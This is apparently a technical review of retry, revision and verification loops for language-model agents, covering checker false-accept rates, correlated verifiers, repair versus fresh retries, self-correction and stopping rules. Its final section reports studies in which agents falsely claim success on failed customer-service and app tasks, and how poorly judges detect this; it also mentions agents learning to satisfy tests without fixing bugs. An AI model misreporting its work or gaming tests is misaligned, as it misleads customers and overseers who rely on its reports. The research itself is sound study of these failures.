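Dantas and colleagues report 90,000 trials, all of which reached Verified, with average step counts very close to 4/δ. At δ = 0.1, the mean was 39.9 steps against a predicted 40. Each trial added up four random numbers drawn from the geometric distribution, which the theorem assumes for the time spent in a stage. No trial involved a language model or a verifier. A trial counted as a success if the total was at most 1,000, and no trial could end with a wrong result, so the 100% success rate follows from the design of the simulation. Dantas and colleagues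 list tests with real models as future work, but they also wrongly present the success rate as support for deploying such systems in production.

The result does support budgeting. If you know each stage's success rate δ, and the attempts are roughly independent, you can estimate the average total number of attempts by adding 1/δ for each stage, even if the rates differ.

The theorem also bounds the probability of unusually long runs, for use in setting timeouts, but this bound is wrong. It limits the probability of needing more than k steps to at most a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ. At δ = 0.5 the constant is 8, so fewer than one run in 1,000 should need more than 13 steps. The true figure is 4.6%, and in the simulation itself the 99th percentile was 17 steps. The bound fails because a run is still going after k steps if it has had at most three successes. The number of ways to place those successes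 among k steps grows with k, so no fixed constant is large enough for every k. A timeout can instead be set using the binomial probability of fewer than four successes in k steps.

### Adding a second absorbing state

Suppose that every stage of this pipeline has a checker like the test suite above, and that a wrong result moves on to the next stage just as a right one does. Then δ is 0.34, and the pipeline finishes after 11.8 attempts on average. The probability that all four stages are right is 0.794⁴, or 40%, by Zhao and colleagues' formula for chains of steps. If α rises to 0.5, δ rises to 0.62, and the pipeline finishes in 6.5 attempts on average, but the probability that all four stages are right falls to 3.6%. In a model whose only end state is Verified, the second pipeline is better because it finishes sooner and the model does not distinguish right results from wrong ones.

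Wrong acceptance still matters in this pipeline, even though formal verification software makes far fewer mistakes than a typical test suite. The model may write the specification as well as the code, in which case Verified can mean that the code satisfies the wrong specification.

A wrong acceptance can also prevent halting. If an early stage passes a bad result, a later stage may have no chance of success, and without a cap the pipeline will retry it forever. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*. They study N steps in a row, each with at most R attempts, and assume nothing about how often the checker rejects results after an earlier mistake. The worst-case expected number of attempts then grows in proportion to N + NR/log(N + 1). This is less than the maximum of NR because a step whose results are almost always rejected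 uses many attempts but is also likely to run out of them and end the run.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses two absorbing states, success and fatal failure. In one of its examples, a team's refund agent passes 72% of tasks on a benchmark, and the team wants to know what a larger step budget would do. If Verified were the only absorbing state, the predicted success rate would always approach 100% as the budget grew. With a failure state, the probability of success by step d levels off at some value R∞, which a bigger budget can't raise. (In the uncapped bug-fixing loop, R∞ is 79%.) The method groups the steps in recorded runs into states, counts the moves between them, and tests whether the current state predicts the next move well enough without the earlier history. On seven controlled sets of traces, a chain fitted to half of the runs predicted the success curve of the other half to within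 5.3 percentage points. The method hasn't yet been tested on traces from real benchmarks. Its single failure state also combines wrong acceptance with exhaustion, so you can't get r from it.

Some evidence from a real model suggests that waiting times follow the simple law. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps, and it erred on about 4.9% of steps. A program checked the work after every k steps and sent the model back to the last checkpoint if it found a mistake. For checks every 1, 4 and 16 steps, they predicted in advance 1.05, 1.22 and 2.23 attempts per segment, and measured 1.05, 1.21 and 2.08. However, the checking program was perfect, so these runs couldn't end in a wrong acceptance either.

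### Are all the outputs correct?

Wei gives a correctness theorem for Graph Harness, the proposed design in which an agent follows a fixed plan of steps. Each step v has a validation check with reliability p_v. Wei states in Theorem 6.3 that if every step has passed validation and validation errors are independent, the probability that all outputs are correct is at least the product of the p_v.

Whether this is true depends on the definition of p_v, which is ambiguous. The definition gives p_v as the probability that validation "correctly identifies a passing output", and 1 − p_v as the probability of a false positive. That probability could be either the share of accepted outputs that are wrong (1 − r) or the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts (α).

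If p_v means r, the theorem holds. Two steps like the bug-fixing loop, each with r = 0.794, are both correct with probability 0.794² = 63%, which equals the theorem's bound. If p_v means 1 − α, the theorem is false. It gives a lower bound of 0.9² = 81% for the same two steps, and of 90% for a single step that the model can never do, where every accepted output is wrong. This version of the bound holds for a single step only if p/(1 − p) is at least (1 − α)/β. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, that means the model succeeds on at least half of its attempts.

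The mistake is easy to make because α is the quantity people can measure by feeding a checker deliberately broken work. Bhardwaj and colleagues read 1 − p_v as the probability that validation wrongly accepts, and offer their measurements of α as the theorem's missing number. But calculating r from α also requires β and the agent's own success rate.

Wei adds that p_v is very close to 1 for syntactic checks, such as whether a required field exists. This is true if "correct" means well formed, but a format check would always pass a refund record that has every required field and the wrong amount.

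Even without the independence assumption, the probability that all steps are correct is at least 1 minus the sum of their error rates, as Aksu notes. For ten steps that are each 99% reliable, this lower bound is 90%, close to the 90.4% under independence.

### Do retries make wrong acceptances more likely?

Bhardwaj and colleagues object that Wei's bound leaves out the number of retries, since a validator that gets more chances to make a mistake is more likely to make one. Liu and colleagues prove that, with generation and checking fixed, the reliability of accepted results doesn't depend on the retry cap. Both are right, because the first claim is about the chance of at least one mistake across all the retries, and the second is about how often an accepted result is correct.

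If an agent submits five wrong fixes and each has a 0.1 probability of passing the tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. This chance approaches 100% as the number of wrong fixes grows. But extra attempts also give correct fixes more chances to pass, and if attempts are independent, the chances of accepting a wrong fix and of accepting a correct one grow in the same proportion.

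| Cap on attempts | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Exhausted | Correctness given acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 66.0% | 79% |
| 3 | 56.6% | 14.7% | 28.7% | 79% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 18.0% | 12.5% | 79% |
| None | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0% | 79% |

Which column matters depends on how harmful a wrong acceptance is compared with giving up. If an exhausted run goes to a human who fixes the bug, and a wrong acceptance goes to customers, raising the cap from one to five could well do more harm than good even though r is constant. Wei's theorem can leave out the retry budget because it is about runs in which every step has already passed.

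Retries can't make up for a poor checker in a long task. Under Liu and colleagues' threshold, a 100-step task has a guaranteed 95% chance of getting every step right only if fewer than 0.05% of the results accepted at each step are wrong, however many attempts the loop allows. A system that can repair earlier mistakes might manage with a less accurate checker. When they assume an error rate of 0.02% and a checker that rejects half of all attempts, a cap of 12 attempts per step gives a success probability above 95.6%. The expected total is then under 200 attempts, although the caps would allow 1,200.

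### When some tasks are harder than others

So far, every attempt has had the same 30% chance of success. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half. The average single-attempt success rate is still 30%, and the checker is unchanged.

| Round | Tasks still running that are impossible | Correctness among results accepted in this round |
|---|---|---|
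| 1 | 50% | 79% |
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 82% | 52% |
| 4 | 91% | 35% |
| 5 | 95% | 20% |

The first round is the same as in the earlier example. After that, the easier tasks finish and leave the loop, while the impossible ones stay and the agent keeps submitting wrong fixes for them. By round 5 almost every remaining task is impossible, so four out of five acceptances are wrong. The tests haven't changed, but a fix that passes on the fifth attempt is much more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first.

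Without a cap, this loop runs for 5.9 rounds on average, and 47% of its accepted results are correct. The formulas for independent attempts give 2.9 rounds and 79%. With these tasks, raising the cap from three rounds to five adds about 3 correct acceptances and about 7 wrong ones per 100 tasks. The restart figure of 3.70 rounds does not hold either, because no number of restarts produces a correct fix for an impossible task.

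Real attempts seem to vary in this way. When Zhao and colleagues sampled GPT-6 Astra repeatedly at different points in the arithmetic chains, the error rate differed sharply between points, and a single pooled rate didn't fit the data. Their predictions of average cost were still accurate, so a statistical model can be accurate enough for setting a budget but too inaccurate for deciding which results to trust.

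Feedback breaks independence in another way. An agent that reads the failed tests may do better on its next attempt, which raises p in later rounds, but it may also learn to satisfy the tests without fixing the bug, which raises α. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### Checkers that share blind spots

A second checker might raise r even if retries can't. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeating an independent check on the same answer, which strengthens verification, from sampling new answers, which is only a way of searching.

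Suppose the loop accepts a fix only if two checkers pass it, each with β = 0.9 and α = 0.1. If they err independently, the second pass multiplies the odds that the fix is correct by 9 again, and r rises from 79% to 97.2%. A third checker raises it to 99.7%. However, the checkers together reject more correct fixes, so with two of them an uncapped loop needs 4 rounds on average instead of 2.94. Aksu proves that the number of checkers needed grows only with the logarithm of the target error rate. If r starts at 55% and each pass multiplies the odds by 4, five checkers are enough to reach 99.9%.

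The independence assumption is strong. It requires that when a fix is wrong, the chance that one checker passes it doesn't depend on whether another checker did. This seems very unlikely to hold if both checkers are the same model with slightly different prompts. Aksu also shows that checkers all using the same evidence can't do better than the best single decision based on that evidence.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, drops this assumption and gives each wrong answer its own false-accept rate. The rate is near 0 for obvious errors and near 1 for errors that fall where the checkers are weak. A wrong answer with rate α passes k checkers with probability αᵏ, so the chance that a random wrong answer passes all of them is the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers. This is larger than the kth power of the average α, unless every error has the same rate.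 The difference arises because the wrong answers that pass the first checker are mostly the ones that are hard to detect, so the second checker faces a harder set.

For example, suppose 5% of the agent's wrong fixes contain a timing error that none of the checkers can detect, and each checker passes the other wrong fixes 5.3% of the time. Each checker's average false-accept rate is still 10%, so testing any one checker would give the same α as before.

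| Checkers that must all pass | Correctness given acceptance, independent errors | With the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 86.2% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 83.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 74.9% |

The second checker helps much less than it would if the checkers' errors were independent, and the third makes accepted results less reliable. After two checkers, almost all the remaining wrong fixes have the timing error, which no additional checker will reject, while each checker still rejects 10% of the correct fixes. With ten checkers, accepted results are less reliable than with one.

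If the checkers never rejected a correct fix, adding more would at least do no harm, but r would still have a ceiling. Write s for the share of wrong answers that always pass. As the number of checkers grows, r approaches

p/(p + (1 − p)s),

which is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 89.6% in this example. Han also treats cases with no perfect blind spot, in which false-accept rates are spread smoothly between 0 and 1. Reliability can then approach 100%, but slowly. With p = 0.5, an average α of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, the independence formula predicts 99.8% after five checkers and the true figure is 95.3%. The formula understates the failure rate by a factor of 20.

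In the model used here, a loop that generates a new answer after each rejection becomes less reliable, as well as slower, when its checker rejects correct answers. Han suggests that these rejections only add time, but r = pβ/q gets smaller as β falls, because every correct fix that the checker rejects gives a later wrong fix another chance to pass. The decline in the last column of the table therefore applies to retry loops as well.

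To estimate the correlation, you need only two verdicts on each of a sample of the agent's own wrong answers. Errors from another source could fail to reveal the blind spots that this agent and its checkers share. The ceiling is much harder to measure. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer could barely distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty could distinguish them. All of Han's tests use synthetic data, so this model leaves open how strongly real agents and checkers share errors. If the correlation is high, Han recommends spending money on a different kind of checker, such as another model family or a tool that gathers new evidence. For the timing error, one test that triggers it would help more than any number of checkers that can't detect it.

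## Experiments on loops that retry or revise

Attempts are independent only if each one starts from scratch. Many agents instead show the model its last attempt and ask for a better one, so the fourth attempt depends on what the model wrote in the third. Experimenters have studied three designs:

- In a fresh retry, the model gets the original prompt again, with no trace of earlier attempts. The loop stops when a checker passes an answer.
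- In revision with outside feedback, the model sees its failed attempt together with evidence it didn't write, such as test results or a compiler error.
- In self-correction, the model sees its previous answer, and often its own critique of that answer, but no new evidence.

The first two designs have a checker that can stop the loop. In self-correction nothing outside the model judges the answer.

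### Fresh retries

Repeated sampling, which some researchers hoped in 2024 would let a weak model match a strong one, does find correct answers, but something still has to pick them out. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalyses answers that Brown and colleagues released in 2024 with *Large Language Monkeys*. With enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 98% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, but taking its most common answer worked for only about 43% of them.

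Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a checker's mistakes limit the accuracy this method can reach. They had models write many programs for each task in benchmarks of short Python problems, and used the benchmarks' original unit tests as the checker. They then used much larger test suites to determine which of the passing programs were correct. A model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct (r in the formulas for independent attempts), however many attempts it gets. This share was lower for weaker models, and for several of them it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would let them match that accuracy.

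Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts are worth making when wrong programs do harm. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a set number of points, and giving up earned nothing. When the penalty for a wrong program was four points, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though making an attempt lost no points. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

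If every task were equally hard, the best cap would be either zero or unlimited. It was finite here because some tasks were harder than others, which made later passes more likely to be wrong, as in the earlier example of mixed tasks. The best number of attempts, which the paper summarizes as often below ten, therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on how serious a mistake is.

Iyengar's later work accounts for differences in difficulty by applying the formula to each task separately and averaging the results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in the mathematics set on 27% of attempts, on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

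Iyengar also proves that false acceptances lower the success rate after N attempts by at most N times the average false-accept rate. With five attempts and a 1% rate, the loss is at most five percentage points, so a slightly faulty checker does little damage in a short loop. Iyengar's method, which uses a small sample of tasks with known answers, chose budgets within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting, which is a good reason not to treat "under ten attempts" as a constant.

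### Repair or start again?

Verma (2026) argues in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* that comparing repair loops with a single attempt credits the feedback with gains that come from simply trying again. Verma gave three small coding models up to eight retries on 378 Python tasks. For the smallest model, showing the failed program and its test output raised the success rate from 56.6% to 68.8%, but fresh retries raised it to 74.9%. Showing the failed program with only a notice that it was wrong also reached 68.8%, so the test output made no measurable difference.

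When the models could see their failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. Verma calls this anchoring. It did less harm to models whose first attempts were better, and for the largest model, with seven billion parameters, the designs were statistically tied.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) found that repair worked better with larger models. On 164 Python problems with up to five attempts each, repair beat fresh retries for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% vs. 90.9% solved) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% vs. 86.0%). The two designs tied for Qwen3 32B, and repair did worse for Llama 3.1 8B. These gaps are small; the 70B model's is four problems. The sampling settings also differed, because the repair loop always took the model's most likely output while the fresh retries were more random.

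Arimbur adds that repair used up to 54% fewer tokens, but I would not be able to justify much weight on that comparison.

The repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, but the other arm generated five programs for every problem, even when an earlier one had passed. A loop of fresh retries that stopped at the first pass would probably have used less compute than repair.

Each experiment used the same tests both to stop the loop and to score the result, so an incorrect program that passed the tests counted as a success. The experiments compare how often loops reach an accepted outcome, which may not be a correct halt.

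A comparison in the proof language Lean avoids this problem because Lean's checker accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tested a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-27B, and a specialist one, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on difficult mathematics problems. In their first experiment, they paired each problem with one fixed failed proof, varied what the model saw, and sampled four new proofs under each condition. The table shows how many problems had at least one valid proof among the four.

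| What the model saw besides the theorem | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, plus the compiler error | 41 | 30 |
| The same notice, plus its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same notice, plus its own failed proof and the error | 40 | 12 |
| The same notice, plus a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

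Including the model's own failed proof in the prompt hurt performance. A failed proof of a different theorem did no comparable harm, so the longer prompt can't explain the drop. DeepSeek-Prover copied its failed proof exactly in 60.8% of new attempts, and Qwen did so in 16.6%. For Qwen, adding the compiler error recovered most of the loss, mainly on problems where the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. No form of feedback clearly beat the plain instruction for either model.

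The second experiment ran for up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. The repair loop added failed proofs and their errors to the prompt, and dropped the oldest when the prompt grew too long. Fresh retries had a higher success rate than repair with both models. Qwen's rates were 62.8% with fresh retries and 44.5% with repair, a gap of 18.3 percentage points. With so few problems, this gap could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from 41.8 points in favour of fresh retries to 5.3 in favour of repair. DeepSeek-Prover's gap was 50.7 points (75.3% against 24.5%), and its interval excludes zero.

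Comparing equal numbers of attempts favours repair, because each repair attempt used more than 9,000 input tokens on average and a fresh one used fewer than 150. When each design had a total budget of 200,000 tokens, the gaps grew to 25.9 and 73.5 points. Repair did best when Li and Li counted only generated tokens. On that measure, the two designs performed equally well with Qwen at a budget of 20,000 tokens, but repair still did worse with DeepSeek-Prover.

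Li and Li ran Qwen with reasoning mode off and chose problems that the models usually fail. They also cite a contrary result from Requena and colleagues (2026), who found that refinement needed fewer samples and less money than repeated single attempts. The system in that study used frontier models, searched a library of existing results and managed what stayed in the context. The evidence against repair is therefore strongest for smaller models that reread their raw failures.

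Repair can also undo finished work. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), coding agents repeated long programming tasks with feedback from the previous turn. Most of the improvement came in the second turn. On tests that the code had passed before the agent changed anything, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 95% to 90% in the third turn, while GPT-5.3-Codex's rose from 95% to 100%.

### The condition for a revision loop to help

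Each round of revision can fix wrong answers and break right ones. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, states when the fixes outweigh the breakages. Let p be the probability that the answer is right before the round, and define four rates:

- c is the catch rate, the probability that the check flags a wrong answer.
- φ is the fix rate, the probability that revision corrects a wrong answer that the check has flagged. (Dastidar writes this as r, which already stands for correctness given acceptance.)
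- f is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the check flags a right answer.
- b is the breakage rate, the probability that revision spoils a right answer after a false alarm.

In terms of the earlier checker, c is 1 − α and f is 1 − β. After one round, the probability of a right answer is

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cφ,

so the round helps if and only if

(1 − p)cφ > pfb.

Suppose p = 0.9, c = 0.6, φ = 0.5, f = 0.1 and b = 0.5. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 start out right and 100 wrong. The check flags 60 of the wrong answers, and revision fixes 30 of those. The check also flags 90 of the right answers, and revision breaks 45 of those. That leaves 885 right answers, so reliability falls from 90% to 88.5%, even though the check catches most errors and rarely raises a false alarm.

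The same reviser would help a weaker model. If only half the answers start out right, one round fixes 150 and breaks 25, which raises reliability to 62.5%. The break-even point is cφ/(cφ + fb), or 85.7% here. If the rates stay the same from round to round, repeated revision moves reliability towards 85.7%, whether it starts above or below, and a larger cap only brings it closer.

Dastidar estimated these rates for a commercial agent made by Leni, Dastidar's own company. After the agent edits a spreadsheet, separate software recalculates the formulas, and a small model trained for the job compares the results with the task. The agent's first version was wrong on 40 of 397 benchmark tasks. The check flagged eight of these and revision fixed six, so c is about 0.20 and φ about 0.75. The check flagged none of the 357 correct versions, so f is near zero and b remains unmeasured.

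This loop added 1.5 percentage points of the total 11-point improvement over the bare model. The estimate of φ rests on only eight flags. The conclusion that the loop helped is better supported, because even if f were 1%, roughly the upper limit for this sample, and every false alarm ruined a correct spreadsheet, the loss would be 0.9 points, less than the gain. When the model that had made the edits also did the checking, the number of fixes fell from six to two, though Dastidar tried this only once.

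### Better detection with poor repair

Catching more errors doesn't help much if revision rarely fixes them. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) shows this with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model answered 27.82% of them correctly on the first try. A detector read the model's written working and flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retrying fixed 58 of the wrong answers and made 50 of the 67 right ones wrong, for a net gain of eight.

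The detector missed two-thirds of the wrong solutions because they contained no false equation. In these, the model had chosen the wrong calculation and carried it out correctly. Hegde therefore added a second test, which changes one number in the question, runs the model's written working as a program with the new number, and checks whether the result matches the model's own answer to the changed question. Among the answers that the test could assess, agreement raised the chance that a solution was right from 31.6% to 60.6%.

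Hegde then used this test to choose between the first answer and the retry. Accuracy rose to 28.96%, a gain of 15 questions that was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). A loop that replaces every flagged answer meets the condition above only if at least b/(φ + b) of the flagged answers are wrong. Here φ was 12.3% and b was 74.6%, so the minimum was 85.9%. Of the answers the detector flagged, 87.6% were wrong, only 1.7 percentage points above the minimum. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector would gain only five percentage points with the same number of retries. These rates may not hold for a stronger model, which would presumably break fewer right answers and fix more wrong ones.

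### Self-correction without new evidence

When a model reviews its own answers, experiments usually measure only the overall share of wrong answers that become right and of right answers that become wrong, which correspond to cφ and fb. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these shares for 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of 28 on a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

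The change in accuracy depended heavily on starting accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers to school mathematics problems and changed 19% of its right ones to wrong ones. It gained 25.5 percentage points because only 17.4% of its answers were right at the start. Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers on the reading questions and changed just 5.4% of its right ones to wrong ones, but it lost 1.1 points because 89.3% of its answers were already right.

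The 8B model's gain may not reflect better reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that a Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 81.55% on the same mathematics benchmark before any correction, so something in Zhang's set-up, possibly formatting, probably lowered the scores of the first answers. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in an answer's content from changes in its format, and warns that repairing the format can look like self-correction.

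Running a loop for longer can make answers less accurate. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell as it refined its answers, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent answers from the same model rose steadily.

Self-correction also has clear successes. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) pooled results from five models and found gains on every benchmark. Self-correction helped most on satisfiability problems, in which the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and removed about two-thirds of the errors on them. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these problems rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%.

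Such answers are hard to find but easy to check, since the model only has to substitute the values into the formula, so the catch rate should be high and false alarms few. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of these problems, but on up to 13.25% of general reasoning and expert knowledge questions. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with fresh retries, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

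The results also depend on the revision procedure. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* reports that Self-Refine raised DeepSeek-V3's scores on four of six benchmarks and lowered the other two by less than one point each, while Reflexion-v1 lowered all six, one of them by 25 points. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports consistent gains for four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, from a method that first distils the task. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit critique raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 55.6% to 58.0%. Self-correction can therefore work, but a team would need to measure both rates on its own tasks before relying on it.

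### When the draft stops changing

A loop without a checker often stops when the draft stops changing. If the reviser is a function R that takes a draft and returns a new one, such a draft x is a fixed point, meaning R(x) = x. Whether x is a fixed point depends on R and x, while its correctness depends on the specification. For example, a reviser that only improves style will leave unchanged a polished message that promises the wrong refund. A correct draft may not be a fixed point, because the reviser may introduce an error.

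Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 research abstracts ten times each. With the model's randomness setting at zero, every abstract reached a round that changed nothing, after 2.6 rounds on average. But four of the 50 changed again in the last round, which could not happen if the model were deterministic. One unchanged round therefore doesn't prove that a draft will stay unchanged.

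A second model preferred the final version of all ten abstracts it judged, mostly for clarity and style. GPT-5.5 had instructions to preserve every claim and number, so a false claim in the original should have survived all ten rounds.

Zhang's results for OLMo-3-7B show more plainly that a stable answer can be wrong. The model reviewed its answers to 1,319 mathematics problems, and the loop kept each answer unless the model asked to change it. The loop kept 1,301 answers, of which only 533 were right. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that wrong first answers to multiple-choice questions also tended to persist through later rounds.

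*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* describes a rule that stops a loop when the draft has nearly stopped changing in meaning. After each round, software converts the draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and measures its distance from the previous draft's embedding. The loop stops when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, so that one chance small change doesn't end the run. The full rule adds a quality score from a judge model. Shrivastava writes in the summary that the draft must stop both changing and improving, but in the printed code either is enough to stop the loop.

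Shrivastava conjectures that the distance between successive drafts does not grow on average. The test runs support this, since the distances fell significantly overall, but only about 5% of runs had a distance that fell every round. The main results come from 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages:

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
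|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Draft settles | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full rule with quality score | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best round, chosen in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Stopping when the draft settled saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable change in quality. It failed a formal test that quality was at most 0.02 worse, however, so a small loss remains possible. The rule could also stop a run when the critic approved the draft, but approval never stopped one early. A cap of three rounds saved more tokens. Keeping the first draft gave the highest average score of any practical rule and passed the formal test, although its advantage over six rounds was not significant.

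The full rule used fewer rounds but more than twice the tokens, because the judge had to score every draft. The judge also had the reference answer, so the rule as tested couldn't run on questions without a known answer. An eight-billion-parameter model did the writing, criticising and judging. Many of the questions needed only a short answer, which left little for revision to improve.

Choosing the best-scoring round in hindsight raised quality by 0.115, which Shrivastava takes as evidence that finding the best draft is harder than deciding when to stop. Some of that gain is probably noise, since the highest of six noisy scores would be above average even if all six drafts were equally good.

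## Agents' completion reports compared with what happened

Thirteen of the 17 agent frameworks in Wang and colleagues' survey end a normal run on a signal from the model. In such a loop, the agent's own report acts as the checker. Its false-accept rate, α, is the share of failed runs in which the agent reports success. Researchers need a record of the outcome that doesn't depend on what the agent wrote to measure α.

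### False success in customer service

The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench has such a record in the final state of its environment. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used it to study 9,876 published runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent failed in 1,730 of these runs. Advani searched the agent's closing message in each failed run for claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A failed run with a claim and no admission counted as a false success, and one with both or neither counted as ambiguous.

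| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The share of failures that the agent reports as complete is the α of a loop that accepts its agent's completion reports. How far a customer should trust a message such as "your refund has been processed" depends instead on the share of completion claims that are false. That share would be 7% across the three domains (616 of 8,762 claims) if every successful run also ended with a claim, and higher if some didn't.

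In telecom, unlike in the other domains, the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see whether it works. Advani suggests that this independent check may suppress false success, but treats this as a hypothesis because there is only one such domain, with only 15 cases. Telecom tasks also involve troubleshooting, while many of Advani's phrases suit refunds and bookings, so a message like "your mobile data is working again" would match neither set of phrases. This mismatch can't explain the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the share in the other domains.

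The share of failures that were false successes varied much more between models than between airline and retail tasks. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In the traces Advani inspected, Qwen's reasoning gave reasons why the action should have worked but included no check of whether it had.

A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the phrase-based labels on 91.5% of them. But the labels were assigned without matching each claim to a database entry. If the shop's agent refunds the $40 to the wrong card and reports the refund, the run fails and is labeled a false success. The label fits because the task is incomplete, but refunding the wrong card is a different fault from inventing a refund.

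Advani's other source, AppWorld, sets tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. The agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database field when it finishes, so identifying its claim requires no phrase-matching. Automatic tests check the state of the apps. Advani excluded two agent designs that always write "success" and every run that ended without a status. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the remaining 1,879 failures.

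In Advani's counts, the two remaining designs reported success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false. The share of failures is only about twice as high as on τ²-bench (76% against 36%), but the share of false claims is up to ten times as high. Most of that difference comes from the agents' ability to do the tasks, since an agent that fails more often has more chances to report a false success. The AppWorld models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all far behind current models, so the 75.8% is weak evidence about agents in use today.

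### Can another model spot a false report?

Advani gave τ²-bench runs to five model judges and asked, using five different prompts, whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

The highest score from any judge was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With that message included, the same judge scored 0.576. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so missing information about the task doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Three of the five judges rated runs with confident closing language as much more complete than runs that admitted failure, although both groups had failed. The judges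 date from 2024 and 2025, and a current model might do better.

Advani got better results from much simpler software, classifiers trained on counts of words and word pairs, which reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks not seen in training. They did worse in a new domain. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored about 0.69 at best, and it needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain to approach 0.8.

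Advani also reports that if people can review only 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair because the two test sets had different shares of false successes, about 7% for the classifier and 45% for the judge, based on the published precision and recall figures. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge can find at most 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the classifier's advantage on that measure is unaffected.

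Advani's evaluation may also be circular, because it used phrases in the closing message to label false successes and then trained classifiers whose input could include the same phrases. Removing the 30 most useful features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. A classifier given everything except the closing message scored 0.924, against 0.934 for one given only that message. These controls show that other parts of a run contain useful signals, but both used random splits, so the same tasks could appear in training and testing. A stricter control would compare false successes only with real successes that ended in equally confident language.

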